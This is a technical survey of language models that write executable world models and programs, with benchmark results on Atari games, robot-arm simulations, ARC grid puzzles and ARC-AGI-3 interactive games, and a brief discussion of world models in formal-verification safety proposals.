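The tests used two Atari games, with demonstrations of fewer than 1,000 frames. In Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game known to be hard for reinforcement learning, the agent collected the first key in five of nine attempts, although the demonstration never showed how to get a reward. PPO never collected it, even after 20 million steps. In Pong, the new agent lost by 12 points on average, compared with 17 for WorldCoder and 21 for PPO after 100,000 steps. After 20 million steps, PPO won by 17 points.

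PoE-World's model of Montezuma's Revenge had more than 4,000 lines of code, while WorldCoder's had fewer than 100. In WorldCoder's version, the player could fly around the map and fire bullets, neither of which is possible in the game.

### From camera images to physical laws

*VisualPatchWorld* (Bai and Xiong, 2026) extends the approach to simulated physical tasks seen through a camera. Image-processing software converts each frame into a list of objects with positions and angles. A language model then writes six programs based on different physical ideas and leaves up to 12 constants in each for the software to fit. The software keeps the program that predicts five steps ahead with the smallest error on recordings not used for fitting.

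The reason for separating the law from its constants is easiest to see in a task with a two-part robot arm. If L₁ and L₂ are the lengths of the parts and θ₁ and θ₂ are the joint angles, the fingertip is at

x = L₁ cos θ₁ + L₂ cos(θ₁ + θ₂)
y = L₁ sin θ₁ + L₂ sin(θ₁ + θ₂)

The researchers tested six earlier methods, including WorldCoder and GIF-MCTS, with three language models. None of the programs that ran used sines or cosines. They moved the fingertip as though it floated freely, which can look right for one small step but goes wrong over a longer movement, whatever constants are used. One of the three language models proposed the correct law in every run, and the fitted lengths were within 3% of the true ones. The other two found it only after first writing a library of 24 general mechanisms from mechanics and robotics.

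Pushing a T-shaped block was harder, because the program has to compute where the pusher touches the block and how the block turns. The researchers had the language model write a contact simulator and test it on artificial scenes, for example to check that objects don't pass through each other. Other software estimated the block's shape from the recordings. With these additions, the success rate rose from 12.8% to 92.3%.

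The system learned and planned from camera images alone and succeeded in 87.6% of attempts across four tasks. LeWM, a neural network that predicts in its own internal representation, scored 85.8%. The methods used different planners, so the gap of less than two points shows only that code can compete with neural world models. In a task with a cube, a program that predicts no change scores 69.2%, because the planner falls back on a reasonable default action.

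### How a learned model can fail

Aguilar Martín measured how much one missing rule can weaken a planner, using a small board game in which the player with more material wins if the game reaches its move limit. This rule decides only 2.5% of random games but about half of those between competent players. A program without the rule passed every test on random games and was correct on more than 98% of the states its planner visited. But that planner won only 40.4% of its games against one with the correct rules, compared with the 49.5% expected of an equal player.

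Aguilar Martín estimates the expected harm as

danger = play cost × (1 − r)ᴺ

The play cost is the drop in win rate caused by the missing rule, r is the chance that a random game triggers it, and N is the number of recorded games. With r = 2.5%, there is a 60% chance that 20 games contain no example of the rule, and an 8% chance that 100 games contain none. More recordings therefore help the software detect that a rule is missing, but the GPT-5 models never worked out the rule from examples, even when the examples focused on it. WorldCoder's success with teleporters suggests that models can infer some rules from examples, perhaps because a teleporter has an immediate and visible effect.

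Testing the program on the kind of play it will face can catch errors that random games miss. In a game Aguilar Martín designed for the purpose, a faulty inference function passed all 8,156 checks on random games and then lost every match. Replacing one of the 2,000 random games with a game by a competent player exposed the mistake. WorldCoder gets some of this protection automatically, since its record includes the moves its own planner chose.

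Planners can also exploit errors in a model. A planner looks for the best predicted outcome, so it tends to choose states where the prediction is too favourable. In the robot-arm task, Bai and Xiong compared two programs with the same law and almost the same constants, but only one limited how far the elbow could bend. Without that limit, the planner chose angles the arm couldn't reach, and success fell to 82.8%. The error on recorded data barely changed, because the arm rarely came near the limit in the recordings.

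Events that rarely appear in the data cause similar trouble. In a task with two rooms, only 21 of 892 recorded steps touched the wall. The language model wrote a wall simulator that passed its own tests, but the software had too little data to fit it, and the planner still tried to go through the wall.

An exact match to the observed moves may be impossible when the environment is random. If a door sticks one time in ten, the same state and action will sometimes lead to different next states, and no deterministic program can reproduce both. WorldCoder and GIF-MCTS assume a deterministic environment. PoE-World can represent randomness with its probabilities, and a "chance" player can also represent it, provided that the random events have been identified.

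All these methods also depend on a correct description of the current state. When Bai and Xiong kept the same world model but used simpler image processing, success in the robot-arm task fell from 100% to 54.8% because the software confused two positions of the elbow. Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested only two games because they had to adapt their object detector to each one by hand.

### World models in safety proposals

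An executable world model is ordinary code, so people can read, test and correct it before an agent acts on it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes combining a world model that people can analyse with a precise safety specification and a verifier, which produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification according to the model. Where possible, the model should allow for more outcomes than can really happen, so that a plan that is safe in all of them is also safe in reality. In the grid, for example, a cautious model would allow for an untested door being either open or locked. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that this only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches the world. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry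 and biology have nothing like the complete symbolic rules that such proofs need. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply to both, asks how anyone could write a model that safely covers human psychology. The experiments with games and robot arms support part of this criticism, since even in small, closed environments a program could match every recorded move and still lack the rule that mattered. People reading the code can find such a gap only if they already know or suspect the missing rule.

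## Writing programs for ARC's static grid puzzles

In ARC's static puzzles, the solver has to work out the rule from a few solved examples alone. It can't test a rule it is unsure of by trying a new move, as an agent in a game can.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, published ARC in 2019 to test how well a system handles problems it could not have prepared for. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) describe tasks with at least two example pairs of input and output grids, typically three, and one or more new grids to transform. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, with ten possible colours per cell, and the solver gets two attempts. Every task follows a different rule, but all of them require only basic ideas such as objects and counting, not language or factual knowledge.

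The original tasks are now called ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2, released in early 2025, has the same format but more complex rules. People can still solve its tasks without any training, and at least two of the testers solved each one.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, runs a yearly contest on Kaggle, a machine learning competition site. The contest's public leaderboard shows scores on 120 semi-private tasks, and another 120 private tasks decide the winners. Commercial models have received the semi-private tasks through their online interfaces, so those tasks carry some risk of leaking. Anyone can also download a public set of tasks.

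### One puzzle, two routes

In this small puzzle, 0 is an empty cell and the other numbers are colours:

```
Example 1      Example 2      New grid

0 2 0          3 0 0          0 4 0
0 0 0          0 0 3          0 1 0
0 0 0          0 0 0          0 0 0

becomes        becomes        becomes

0 0 0          0 0 0
0 0 0          0 0 0            ?
0 2 0          3 0 3
```

A language model can read all this and write the missing grid cell by cell, which researchers call transduction. Or it can first write a program f that turns each example input xᵢ into its output yᵢ, then run f on the new grid. This is called induction or program synthesis. For a rule in which coloured cells fall to the bottom of their column, the program could be:

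```
def transform(grid):
    columns = []
    for column in zip(*grid):
        cells = [c for c in column if c != 0]
        empty = [0] * (len(column) - len(cells))
        columns.append(empty + cells)
    return [list(row) for row in zip(*columns)]
```

The advantage of a program is that software can test it. The examples come with their correct outputs, so nobody has to write unit tests, as AutoToS requires. The test is only partial, though, as three candidate rules for this puzzle show:

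| Rule | Example 1 | Example 2 | Middle column of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the grid upside down | fits | does not fit | rejected |
| Move each coloured cell to the bottom row | fits | fits | 0, 0, 1 |
| Let coloured cells fall and pile up | fits | fits | 0, 4, 1 |

The second example rules out turning the grid upside down. Neither example has two coloured cells in the same column, so the check can't distinguish the other two rules. Under the "bottom row" rule, colour 1 overwrites colour 4. Most people would probably choose the rule in which cells pile up, because it resembles falling objects and no cell disappears.

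A grid that the model writes directly can't be tested this way, because the solver doesn't know the correct output for the new input. But transduction always produces an answer, even when induction produces none because no program fits.

### Greenblatt's 8,000 programs

Even a partial check makes it worthwhile to generate a very large number of programs. If a model writes a correct program with probability p, the chance that at least one of N independent attempts is correct is

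1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each independent attempt has a probability p = 0.1% of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% for 100 attempts and over 99% for 5,000. The method can therefore work even when almost every attempt is wrong, as long as the software can recognise a correct one.

Ryan Greenblatt (2024), in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, applied this idea to ARC-AGI-1:

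1. GPT-4o receives the puzzle as images and as text, along with handwritten examples of step-by-step reasoning. It writes about 5,000 Python programs.
2. The software runs each program on the example inputs and compares the results with the correct outputs.
3. It takes the 12 most promising programs and shows GPT-4o how their outputs differ from the correct ones. GPT-4o writes about 3,000 revised programs in total.
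4. Every program that reproduces all the examples votes for the grid it produces from the new input. The system submits the three grids with the most votes.

In the small puzzle, if 70 programs let the cells pile up and 30 move them to the bottom row, the system would submit the piled-up version first. Programs that produce the same output count toward the same answer, even if their code is completely different.

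The method solved 50% of 100 tasks from the public test set, with a standard error of five points, and 48% when limited to two submissions per task. The best earlier result on tasks of similar difficulty was 34%, but Greenblatt used over 1,000 times as much computation per task as earlier work. ARC Prize reported that a smaller version with 2,048 programs per task scored 43%.

Without the revision step, the score was 37%. Doubling the number of programs added only about three points, so Greenblatt estimates that sampling alone would have needed 100,000 programs to reach 50%. The 3,000 revisions were far more efficient because many of GPT-4o's mistakes were small. It often misread the grid or was off by one row or column, and it could fix some of these errors when given the wrong output.

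Chollet argued that language models don't really create new programs for the task they are given. Greenblatt replies that choosing among several thousand programs works only if the model's guesses are already close to the right one, since random Python code would almost never fit. He concludes that GPT-4o learns something from the examples, though weakly, given how many attempts it needed.

### Puzzles that suit programs and puzzles that don't

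Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, asked whether models trained to write programs solve the same puzzles as models trained to write grids. They trained both kinds from copies of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the same artificial puzzles, so differences in results could not come from the training problems or the network's design.

The researchers wrote 100 programs by hand to make these puzzles. Each had one function that solved a puzzle and another that generated suitable input grids. Language models then recombined ideas from these programs into 100,000 new puzzles. In one version GPT-4o-mini did all of the language models' work, and in the other the stronger GPT-4 wrote the puzzle descriptions. The table shows the share of 400 public ARC-AGI-1 tasks solved in two tries.

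| Method | Descriptions by GPT-4o-mini | Descriptions by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Induction, 2,048 programs per task | 11.07% | 18.78% |
| Transduction | 13.50% | 15.25% |
| Both combined | 19.50% | 26.50% |

The combined system first looks for a program that fits all the examples and uses the directly written grid only if it finds none. Combining the two methods added six to eight points, more than it would have if they had solved largely the same tasks. When Li and colleagues repeated the training from different random starting points, models of the same kind kept solving the same tasks, so the difference between the methods was not due to chance.

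Programs did better on tasks that needed exact calculation or combining several ideas, while direct answers did better on tasks involving fuzzier visual concepts. For instance, a program can count 17 cells without error, but it's hard to write one that recognises a shape as roughly round.

The study also found that about 9% of the programs that fit all the examples gave the wrong answer for the new grid. In about half of the tasks where this happened, most of the fitting programs were still right, so a majority vote would have corrected the mistake.

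The 2024 contest showed a similar pattern. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that the best systems using only one of the two methods scored about 40%, and that all the top entries combined them.

SOAR, a system by Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025), improves the model as well as the search. The language model writes and revises programs for many puzzles, and the researchers then train it on records of its own searches, much as Gandhi and colleagues did with Stream of Search. SOAR doesn't need human-written solutions or a special programming language for grids. ARC Prize (2025) gives SOAR's best score on ARC-AGI-1 as 52%. Chollet and colleagues describe the same figure as an improvement of up to 52%, but it is more likely a score.

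These results are now history. They come from the easier version of the test and from models that newer ones have far surpassed.

### Refinement loops in 2025

In 2025 the contest moved to ARC-AGI-2, and the top score among 1,455 teams was 24.03%. Chollet and colleagues call the refinement loop the theme of that year. In this loop, a system generates a candidate program, tests it, uses the result to improve it, and repeats. Greenblatt's method revised its programs only once, whereas these systems continue until the program fits or the budget runs out.

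However, Chollet and colleagues use the word "program" broadly enough to include Python code, rules written in English, and even the weights of a neural network. The next table compares an example of each. The Python and English scores come from ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*.

| System | What the loop improves | Tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC | Network weights | Private | 24.03% |
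| Eric Pang's | Python programs | Semi-private | 26.0% |
| Jeremy Berman's | Instructions in English | Semi-private | 29.4% |

NVARC won the 2025 contest with test-time training, continuing to train a neural network on the examples of each new task before answering. Its designers had also trained it on many artificial puzzles beforehand. NVARC did not depend on writing and testing Python code for each puzzle. It cost about $0.20 per task, while Pang's method cost about $4 and Berman's about $30, both outside the contest's limits.

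Berman had used Python for ARC-AGI-1 and valued it because he could test and rank hundreds of functions automatically. He explains in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* that many ARC-AGI-2 rules were too complex to express neatly in Python, and the code became long and fragile. Such rules are easier to describe in English, but no interpreter can run English instructions. A language model has to apply them to each grid and may make mistakes, as it can when it simulates a line of code in Chain of Code. Testing the instructions on the examples also takes model calls, which probably explains part of the higher cost. Berman's lead over Pang was only about four tasks out of 120, so the comparison doesn't show which language is better.

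Program search can also work without a language model. Case and Danger (2026), in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built AlexNot, which evolves programs using hand-designed pattern detectors and looks for programs that are simple as well as accurate. The examples alone are a weak check, because a program with a special case for each one may fit perfectly. Preferring simplicity helps because such a program is longer than one with a general rule.

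AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks for $0.000035 each. When Case and Danger combined it with NVARC, the combined system scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. NVARC alone scored 24.03%, but on a different set of tasks, so the exact gain is uncertain. The result still fits the earlier finding that programs and direct answers complement each other.

Refinement loops also raised the scores of commercial models. A harness from the company Poetiq increased Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, but the cost per task rose 38-fold, from $0.81 to $31.

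### The 2026 contest

For 2026, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* set a target of 85% on the private tasks, within Kaggle's limits on computation. By February, Imbue (2026), an AI company, had reported 95% on the public tasks by evolving code with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same method multiplied Kimi K2.5's score by 2.8 and Gemini 3 Flash's by 1.8. But the public tasks were freely available, and the method used commercial models that contest entries can't call.

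ARC Prize announced the contest results on 4 December 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams scored above 85%. Yi-Chia Chen, competing under the name Fields Model, won with 91.25%, nearly four times the previous year's winning score. All the winning systems are open source and run offline. Faisal attributes the year's progress to "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation" but doesn't break down how the winning systems reached their scores, so it is unclear how much of their success came from writing programs. NVARC's win a year earlier is a reason not to assume that code was essential.

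In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) describes a system in which several agents work on each ARC-AGI-2 task independently. Each agent writes and tests transformation programs in its own workspace. A refiner then inspects their solutions and revises the candidate grids. Like Greenblatt's approach, the system uses tested programs, but each agent can run its code, examine the result and decide what to try next, rather than contribute one program to a pool of thousands.

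The system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, using four L4 graphics processors for up to twelve hours. A contest run includes all 240 semi-private and private tasks, so the limit allows an average of three minutes per task. The language model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, has 176 billion parameters, and each L4 has far less memory than a data centre's best chips, so Frieder had to compress the model heavily. He removed some of its specialised subnetworks, called experts, and stored the weights of the remaining ones with three bits each. He then trained the compressed model to recover its abilities. Other changes stopped the software from reprocessing an agent's whole history after every tool call.

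Frieder used the same model for the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3 and scored 75.56% on its public leaderboard, with one RTX PRO 6000 processor and a limit of nine hours. The agents test ideas about the rules by trying short series of actions. They save confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files, which remain available when the model's context window fills up and a new one begins. The model's weights don't change in response to the test games, so the agents learn during a game only through the text and files.

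Frieder attributes the scores to a combination of many design and training choices. One submission in each track also used weights from additional reinforcement learning. The results show that agents that write programs can score very well on modest hardware, but not how well the same model would do if it wrote the grids directly.

### Does a strong model still need a program search?

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. It is unclear whether Astra could run code during the test, which affects how to interpret the score.

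If Astra had no tools, a model can infer nearly all these rules and apply them cell by cell in its own text, so it no longer needs to write and execute programs to score highly on this test. If Astra could run code, it may have written and checked programs much as Frieder's agents did, and its score would be little evidence of whether it can manage without an interpreter. An earlier reasoning model, o3, gained more from extra reasoning than from Python on abstract puzzles presented as text. This makes it plausible that Astra solved the puzzles without running code, but doesn't establish that it did.

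In either case, an outer search has little left to add on this benchmark. Poetiq's loop raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 23 points in 2025, but no loop could raise Astra's by more than 4.2 points. Program search is still useful for weaker or cheaper models, where a check that takes almost no compute can make up for many wrong guesses.

A high score also doesn't prove that a model would do equally well on unfamiliar kinds of puzzle. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think in 2025, the model correctly matched numbers to ARC's colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that the training data contained many ARC puzzles, but could not determine how much this helped. A secret test set prevents a model from memorising the answers, but the model may still benefit from seeing thousands of similar tasks in training.

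## Coding agents in grid games with unknown rules

An agent in an ARC game can test its ideas about the rules by making moves, but every move counts against its score. A coding agent, a language model that can write files and run programs in its own workspace, can save moves by building a simulator of the game and testing plans in it first. By August 2026, several coding agents had scored close to 100% on the public games of ARC-AGI-3, some with a simulator and some without.

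### The games and their score

Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the designers also avoided letters, numbers and familiar conventions such as green for "go", so the player can't read the rules off the screen.

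Every game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player has learned. ARC Prize made 135 games and published 25 of them, which have 183 levels in total. It keeps 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models and 55 private ones for its contest.

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE). If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent takes a actions, the level score is

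min(1.15, (h / a)²)

and an unfinished level scores 0. Suppose the baseline is 20 actions. An agent that takes 20 scores 100%, one that takes 25 scores 64%, and one that takes 40 scores 25%. An agent that takes only 10 hits the cap of 115%. The equation printed in the technical report squares the cap as well, which would allow 132%, but the report's text gives 115% as the maximum, and *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula above for the official scorer.

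The game score is an average of the level scores, with each level weighted by its number, so the weights in a six-level game add up to 21. If an agent reaches the cap on the first five levels and takes twice the baseline on the last, its score is (15 × 1.15 + 6 × 0.25) / 21, or 89%. The game score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so an agent that never finishes level 6 gets 15/21, or 71%, however fast it was on the earlier levels. The final RHAE is the average over all games.

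Only actions in the game affect the score, so an agent can reason for hours or simulate a million moves in its own program without losing points.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes the study behind the human baseline, in which 458 people took part and nobody saw the same game twice. ARC Prize first used the second-best player on each level as the standard, but found that this rewarded luck and switched to the median of only those who completed the level. On the public games, people finished all the levels in only 145 of 342 attempts, so an agent that scores 100% does considerably better than a typical person.

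### Rodionov's first agent

In May 2026, Rodionov published an agent built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A simple script starts the game, restarts failed levels and sends standard prompts, but knows nothing about any particular game. The agent works in a loop:

1. It plays some moves, and the software records every frame.
2. It writes or revises a Python model of the game. One part applies the rules, another reads the state from a frame and draws the predicted frame, and a third plans.
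3. A verifier replays all the recorded attempts in the model. Each predicted frame must match the observed one in all 4,096 cells, ignoring animations between moves.
4. The script asks the agent to simplify the model.
5. The planner looks for a way to finish the level in the model.
6. A helper program carries out the plan and stops as soon as a prediction is wrong. The agent then returns to step 2.

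Matching every cell can reveal clues that the agent has overlooked. If a bar at the edge of the screen gets one cell shorter with each move, a model that leaves it out fails the replay, and the agent has to work out what the bar means. It may show a limited energy supply. But the agent may also spend its effort on decorative details.

Simplification guards against models that match the record only through special cases. A model might list 12 places where the player once failed to move right. If the agent replaces the list with the rule that walls block movement, the model also works on the next level, where the walls are in different places.

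With GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort, the agent completed 15 of the 25 public games and averaged 58.12% RHAE, compared with 8 games and 41.29% with GPT-5.4. Early harnesses leaked information from outside the games, so Rodionov discarded their results. Technical failures cut short seven of the GPT-5.5 runs. He scored these as they stood instead of restarting them. Runs that go badly take longer and are therefore more likely to be cut short, so restarting them would have favoured the agent.

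Results varied widely between games and between runs. GPT-5.4 scored 100% on a game where GPT-5.5 scored 58%, and GPT-5.5 took more than 1,500 actions in another game without finishing its first level. Rodionov suspects that the agent sometimes settles on a wrong model too early and keeps refining it. WorldCoder's optimism condition was meant to prevent a similar problem, but this agent had no such rule.

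### Which parts of the agent matter?

The May agent combined an executable model, simplification and replay verification, so its score couldn't show which of them helped. In July, Rodionov compared four variants, each adding something to the one before:

- The textual variant keeps a written description of the game in a file.
- The executable variant must also maintain a Python model and a planner, in whatever form it likes.
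- The simplification variant also receives repeated prompts to simplify them.
- The verification variant also gets a fixed format for the model, templates, and programs for exact replay.

Each variant played each of the 25 public games four times, once for every combination of two models and two levels of reasoning effort. The table shows the average RHAE. The last column gives the millions of tokens used in the GPT-5.5 runs at extra-high effort, with input tokens weighted less than output tokens.

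| Variant | GPT-5.4, high | GPT-5.4, extra-high | GPT-5.5, high | GPT-5.5, extra-high | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual | 34.16% | 40.67% | 58.85% | 72.51% | 68 |
| Executable | 33.54% | 44.72% | 51.16% | 69.70% | 74 |
| Simplification | 30.60% | 53.10% | 58.35% | 73.09% | 163 |
| Verification | 39.16% | 53.72% | 65.64% | 74.78% | 222 |

The language model and its reasoning effort usually mattered more than the variant. The average score across the four variants rose from 34% in the first column to 73% in the fourth. Requiring an executable model without checking it raised the score in only one column. With GPT-5.5, it lowered the score at both effort levels, perhaps because the agent spent effort maintaining the simulator instead of playing.

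The verification variant had the highest score in every column, but it used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many tokens as the textual variant. Its lead at GPT-5.5's extra-high effort is also too small to be reliable. In that run, it scored only 4.76% on the game r11l, where it had scored 100% and 86% in two other settings. A score of 95% on that game would have raised its average by 3.6 points, more than its lead over the textual variant.

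All four variants could run Python, so the study doesn't compare agents with and without code. The textual variant wasn't required to maintain a simulator, but it could still write a short search program and discard it after one use. The study also has no variant with verification but without simplification, and the verification variant received templates and other programs along with the replay test, so its lead can't be attributed to replay alone.

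Rodionov then tested two of the variants with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, after some improvements to the software. One variant prompts an agent that keeps failing a level to consider what it might have overlooked.

| Reasoning effort | Textual | Verification | Tokens, textual | Tokens, verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra-high | 92.34% | 98.97% | 32 | 91 |
| Maximum | 95.97% | 98.77% | 31 | 103 |

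At maximum effort, both variants completed all 183 levels. The textual variant took 10,111 actions and the verification variant took 7,758, while the human baselines total 17,135. A strong model can therefore finish these games efficiently without maintaining a simulator, although verification reduced the number of actions.

GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the games became public, so its training data may include material about them. Rodionov hid the names of the games and the benchmark, but a model could still recognise a game from its frames. However, the model's stated training cutoff is February 2026, a month before the benchmark's release, which makes direct exposure less likely.

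### How much the surrounding script contributes

All four variants still ran under a script written for ARC-AGI-3. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, tested how much the script contributed by comparing the textual agent with a general one. The general agent also uses Codex, but its prompts and tools are the same across ARC games, text mazes and ordinary command-line tasks. It gets the same information about the game as the textual agent and can organise its notes in the same way.

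The table shows the average RHAE on the public games, from three complete runs for each figure except the last, which comes from two.

| Agent | GPT-5.5, high | GPT-5.5, extra-high | GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high | GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, told to keep working | 27.57% | 50.45% | 70.81% | 89.59% |
| General, told to stop and report problems | 34.86% | 52.36% | 77.33% | 90.96% |
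| The same, with automatic resets | 45.92% | 61.44% | 84.59% | 93.31% |
| Specialised textual agent | 53.19% | 71.11% | 92.24% | 97.85% |

The first two rows differ only in that the second includes an instruction to stop and report when the agent is unsure how to proceed. The script responds only by reminding the agent of its goal and telling it to carry on, yet scores rose by 1 to 7 points. The same instruction raised the score in seven of eight maze comparisons.

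In the third row, the script restarts a level after the agent loses. The game description already included instructions on when to restart, so the change added no information, but it closed between a third and three fifths of the remaining gap. The specialised agent also sorts its records by level and attempt and must keep a written description of the game.

These improvements may partly come from extra computation. In every column, the better agents also used more tokens. With GPT-5.5 at high effort, the specialised agent used 4.5 times as many tokens as the general agent with the stop-and-report instruction. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, it used only 1.5 times as many, and its lead was also smaller.

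More experience doesn't always help either. Before some of the mazes, the general agent played seven tutorial mazes with open maps. With GPT-5.5, this lowered its score on the maze that followed, in one case from 67% to 58%.

In the repeated runs, the textual agent averaged 97.85% with GPT-5.6 Sol, less than one point below the verification variant's single July run at the same effort. The October version differs slightly from the July one, but any benefit of verification at this level is small.

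### Schema: checking every real move

*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also has a coding agent write a program that predicts the game. The agent decides when to replay the record, when to search, and what to search for, such as the end of the level or a situation that would test an uncertain rule.

In Rodionov's first agent, the model could bypass the program that checks a plan during play. Schema, by contrast, runs such a check on every plan. Before each move, the harness gets the program's prediction, and if the move's actual result differs, it cancels the rest of the plan and shows the agent what happened. As long as the predictions are right, the plan continues without further calls to the language model.

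Zeng and colleagues compared Schema with ordinary coding agents on the public games, using Claude Code for Anthropic's models and Codex for OpenAI's.

| Model | Ordinary coding agent | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% |

With Fable 5, Schema completed all 183 levels using 57% as many actions as the human baseline. Both kinds of agent could run code, so access to an interpreter can't explain the gains of 34 to 41 points.

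But the size of the gain depends heavily on the baseline. Rodionov's general agent also used Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, and it averaged about 90%, not 62%. Schema's lead over that agent would be about six points. It is unclear which differences between the two setups account for this. Rodionov's textual agent scored slightly higher than Schema with the same model, at both effort levels.

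The Opus 4.8 figure is also in some doubt. The paper's figure is 86.1%, but a forum user, westurner, quotes an earlier announcement in which Schema reached 99% with both Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The paper's figure is later and more fully documented.

Zeng and colleagues removed the parts one at a time to find out which ones matter. They used Opus 4.8 on the ten games with the highest human action counts and allowed 2,000 actions per game.

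| Version of Schema | RHAE |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| Without replaying the record | 62.3% |
| Without search in the program | 59.2% |
| Written description instead of a program | 58.8% |
| Without checking predictions during play | 52.4% |

Checking predictions during play made the biggest difference. In the second level of the game ls20, the player needs energy and can refill it at yellow stations, each of which works only once. The agent without this check assumed the stations were reusable and planned 43 moves. The first move showed the mistake, because the station disappeared after the player left it. The agent carried out the other 42 moves anyway, returned to where the station had been and ran out of energy.

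Replaying the whole record also keeps an agent from breaking old predictions while fixing a new one. In a game with mirrors, an agent without the replay tool changed its program to fix a prediction on the third level and broke its predictions for the first. The share of recorded moves that the program explained fell from 98% to 65%, and the agent had no automatic warning.

An agent with an accurate model of the game still has to plan its moves. In the fifth level of ls20, the player has to meet a moving marker at the right moment to rotate a symbol. The version without search started the level with a program that passed all 252 checks, but it worked out its route by hand and took 233 actions, compared with 65 for the complete version.

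In Schema's test, replacing the program with a written description lowered the score by 14 points, while in Rodionov's studies the textual variant often came close to the best one. These results do not conflict much, because Rodionov's verification variant still beat the textual one by 2 to 13 points across six settings, and Schema's test used harder games. Together, the results suggest that a maintained simulator helps a model that would otherwise struggle, and that the strongest models can often manage with notes and a few temporary scripts.

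### Two agents, six roles, or one

Other groups divided the work among several agents. In OPINE-World, one agent plays while another rewrites the simulator and looks for cases where the simulator is wrong. The system replays recorded changes to objects, so the simulator doesn't have to reproduce every cell of the frame. DreamTeam's agents have six fixed roles and share files and an executable world model. In Tycho, one agent stays in charge of the game but can have a second agent build a simulator.

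ARC Prize lists their scores and that of Continual Harness on its community leaderboard. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes an agent that stores memories, writes reusable skills and revises its own prompt as it plays.

| System | RHAE on public games | Cost | Date (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamTeam | 38.1% | $18,000 | May |
| Continual Harness | 20.5% | $774 | June |
| OPINE-World | 78.4% | $1,040 | July |
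| Rodionov's verification agent | 99.0% | $400 | July |
| Tycho | 100.0% | $2,986 | July |

The table can't show which division of labour is best, because the systems also differ in their language models, prompts and budgets. DreamTeam's low score, for example, predates GPT-5.6 Sol. Rodionov's result shows at most that a single agent can do all the jobs.

### Agents without a required simulator

NVIDIA (2026) reached 100% on the public games with AVO, a general coding agent that it first used to speed up programs for graphics processors. AVO has a persistent memory, and a supervisor steps in when the main agent stops making progress. For the ARC games, NVIDIA had the agent interact with the game directly and deliberately didn't build the system around an explicit world model. The interface is partly modelled on VISTA's, which gives the language model images of the game and a complete visual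 record. AVO took 12% fewer actions than VISTA.

NVIDIA used Claude Opus 5 and compares AVO's score with a 30% baseline for the model alone. That baseline probably comes from different games, because Zeng and colleagues list a score of 30.2% for Opus 5 on the harder semi-private set and no score on the public set. They also give the model's training cutoff as May 2026, two months after the public games appeared, so prior exposure to the games is a more serious concern than with GPT-5.6 Sol.

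A much smaller model can use a similar approach. The Duck, an agent by Tufa Labs, won the first milestone prize of the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest in June with Qwen 3.6 27B, which ran locally. Its software turns the game's state into Python variables. The model writes and runs code in a live session, takes an action, and looks at the result. It can view the board as an image or as text, or zoom in on a region. When the conversation gets too long, the software deletes the oldest messages.

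In its prize announcement, ARC Prize reports Tufa Labs' finding that hand-built tools made The Duck worse and that the model did better when it improvised. Tufa Labs attributes its progress to better base models and the use of images. The third-place result is consistent with this finding, since that entry's best run used none of the additional machinery its author had built. But neither result proves that tools are useless, because a tool built for a particular kind of board may fail in ways that general procedures such as replay and search do not.

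GPT-6 Astra is the clearest example of what a strong model builds when it is free to choose. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests in PRO-LONG, a harness that keeps a complete log of the game outside the conversation and lets the model search it with code. Nobody required Astra to write a simulator, but it wrote new tools for each game, including programs to read the board, models of the game, search algorithms and planners.

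In tu93, a maze with guards, Astra started with `maze_solver.py`, which only found routes. When it met guards, it added combat rules in `combat_solver.py`, and later it modelled moving patrols in `patrol_solver.py`. A fourth program, `sync_state.py`, compared predictions with observations. Astra ended up with much the same parts as Rodionov's agent: a transition function, a planner and a check against the record.

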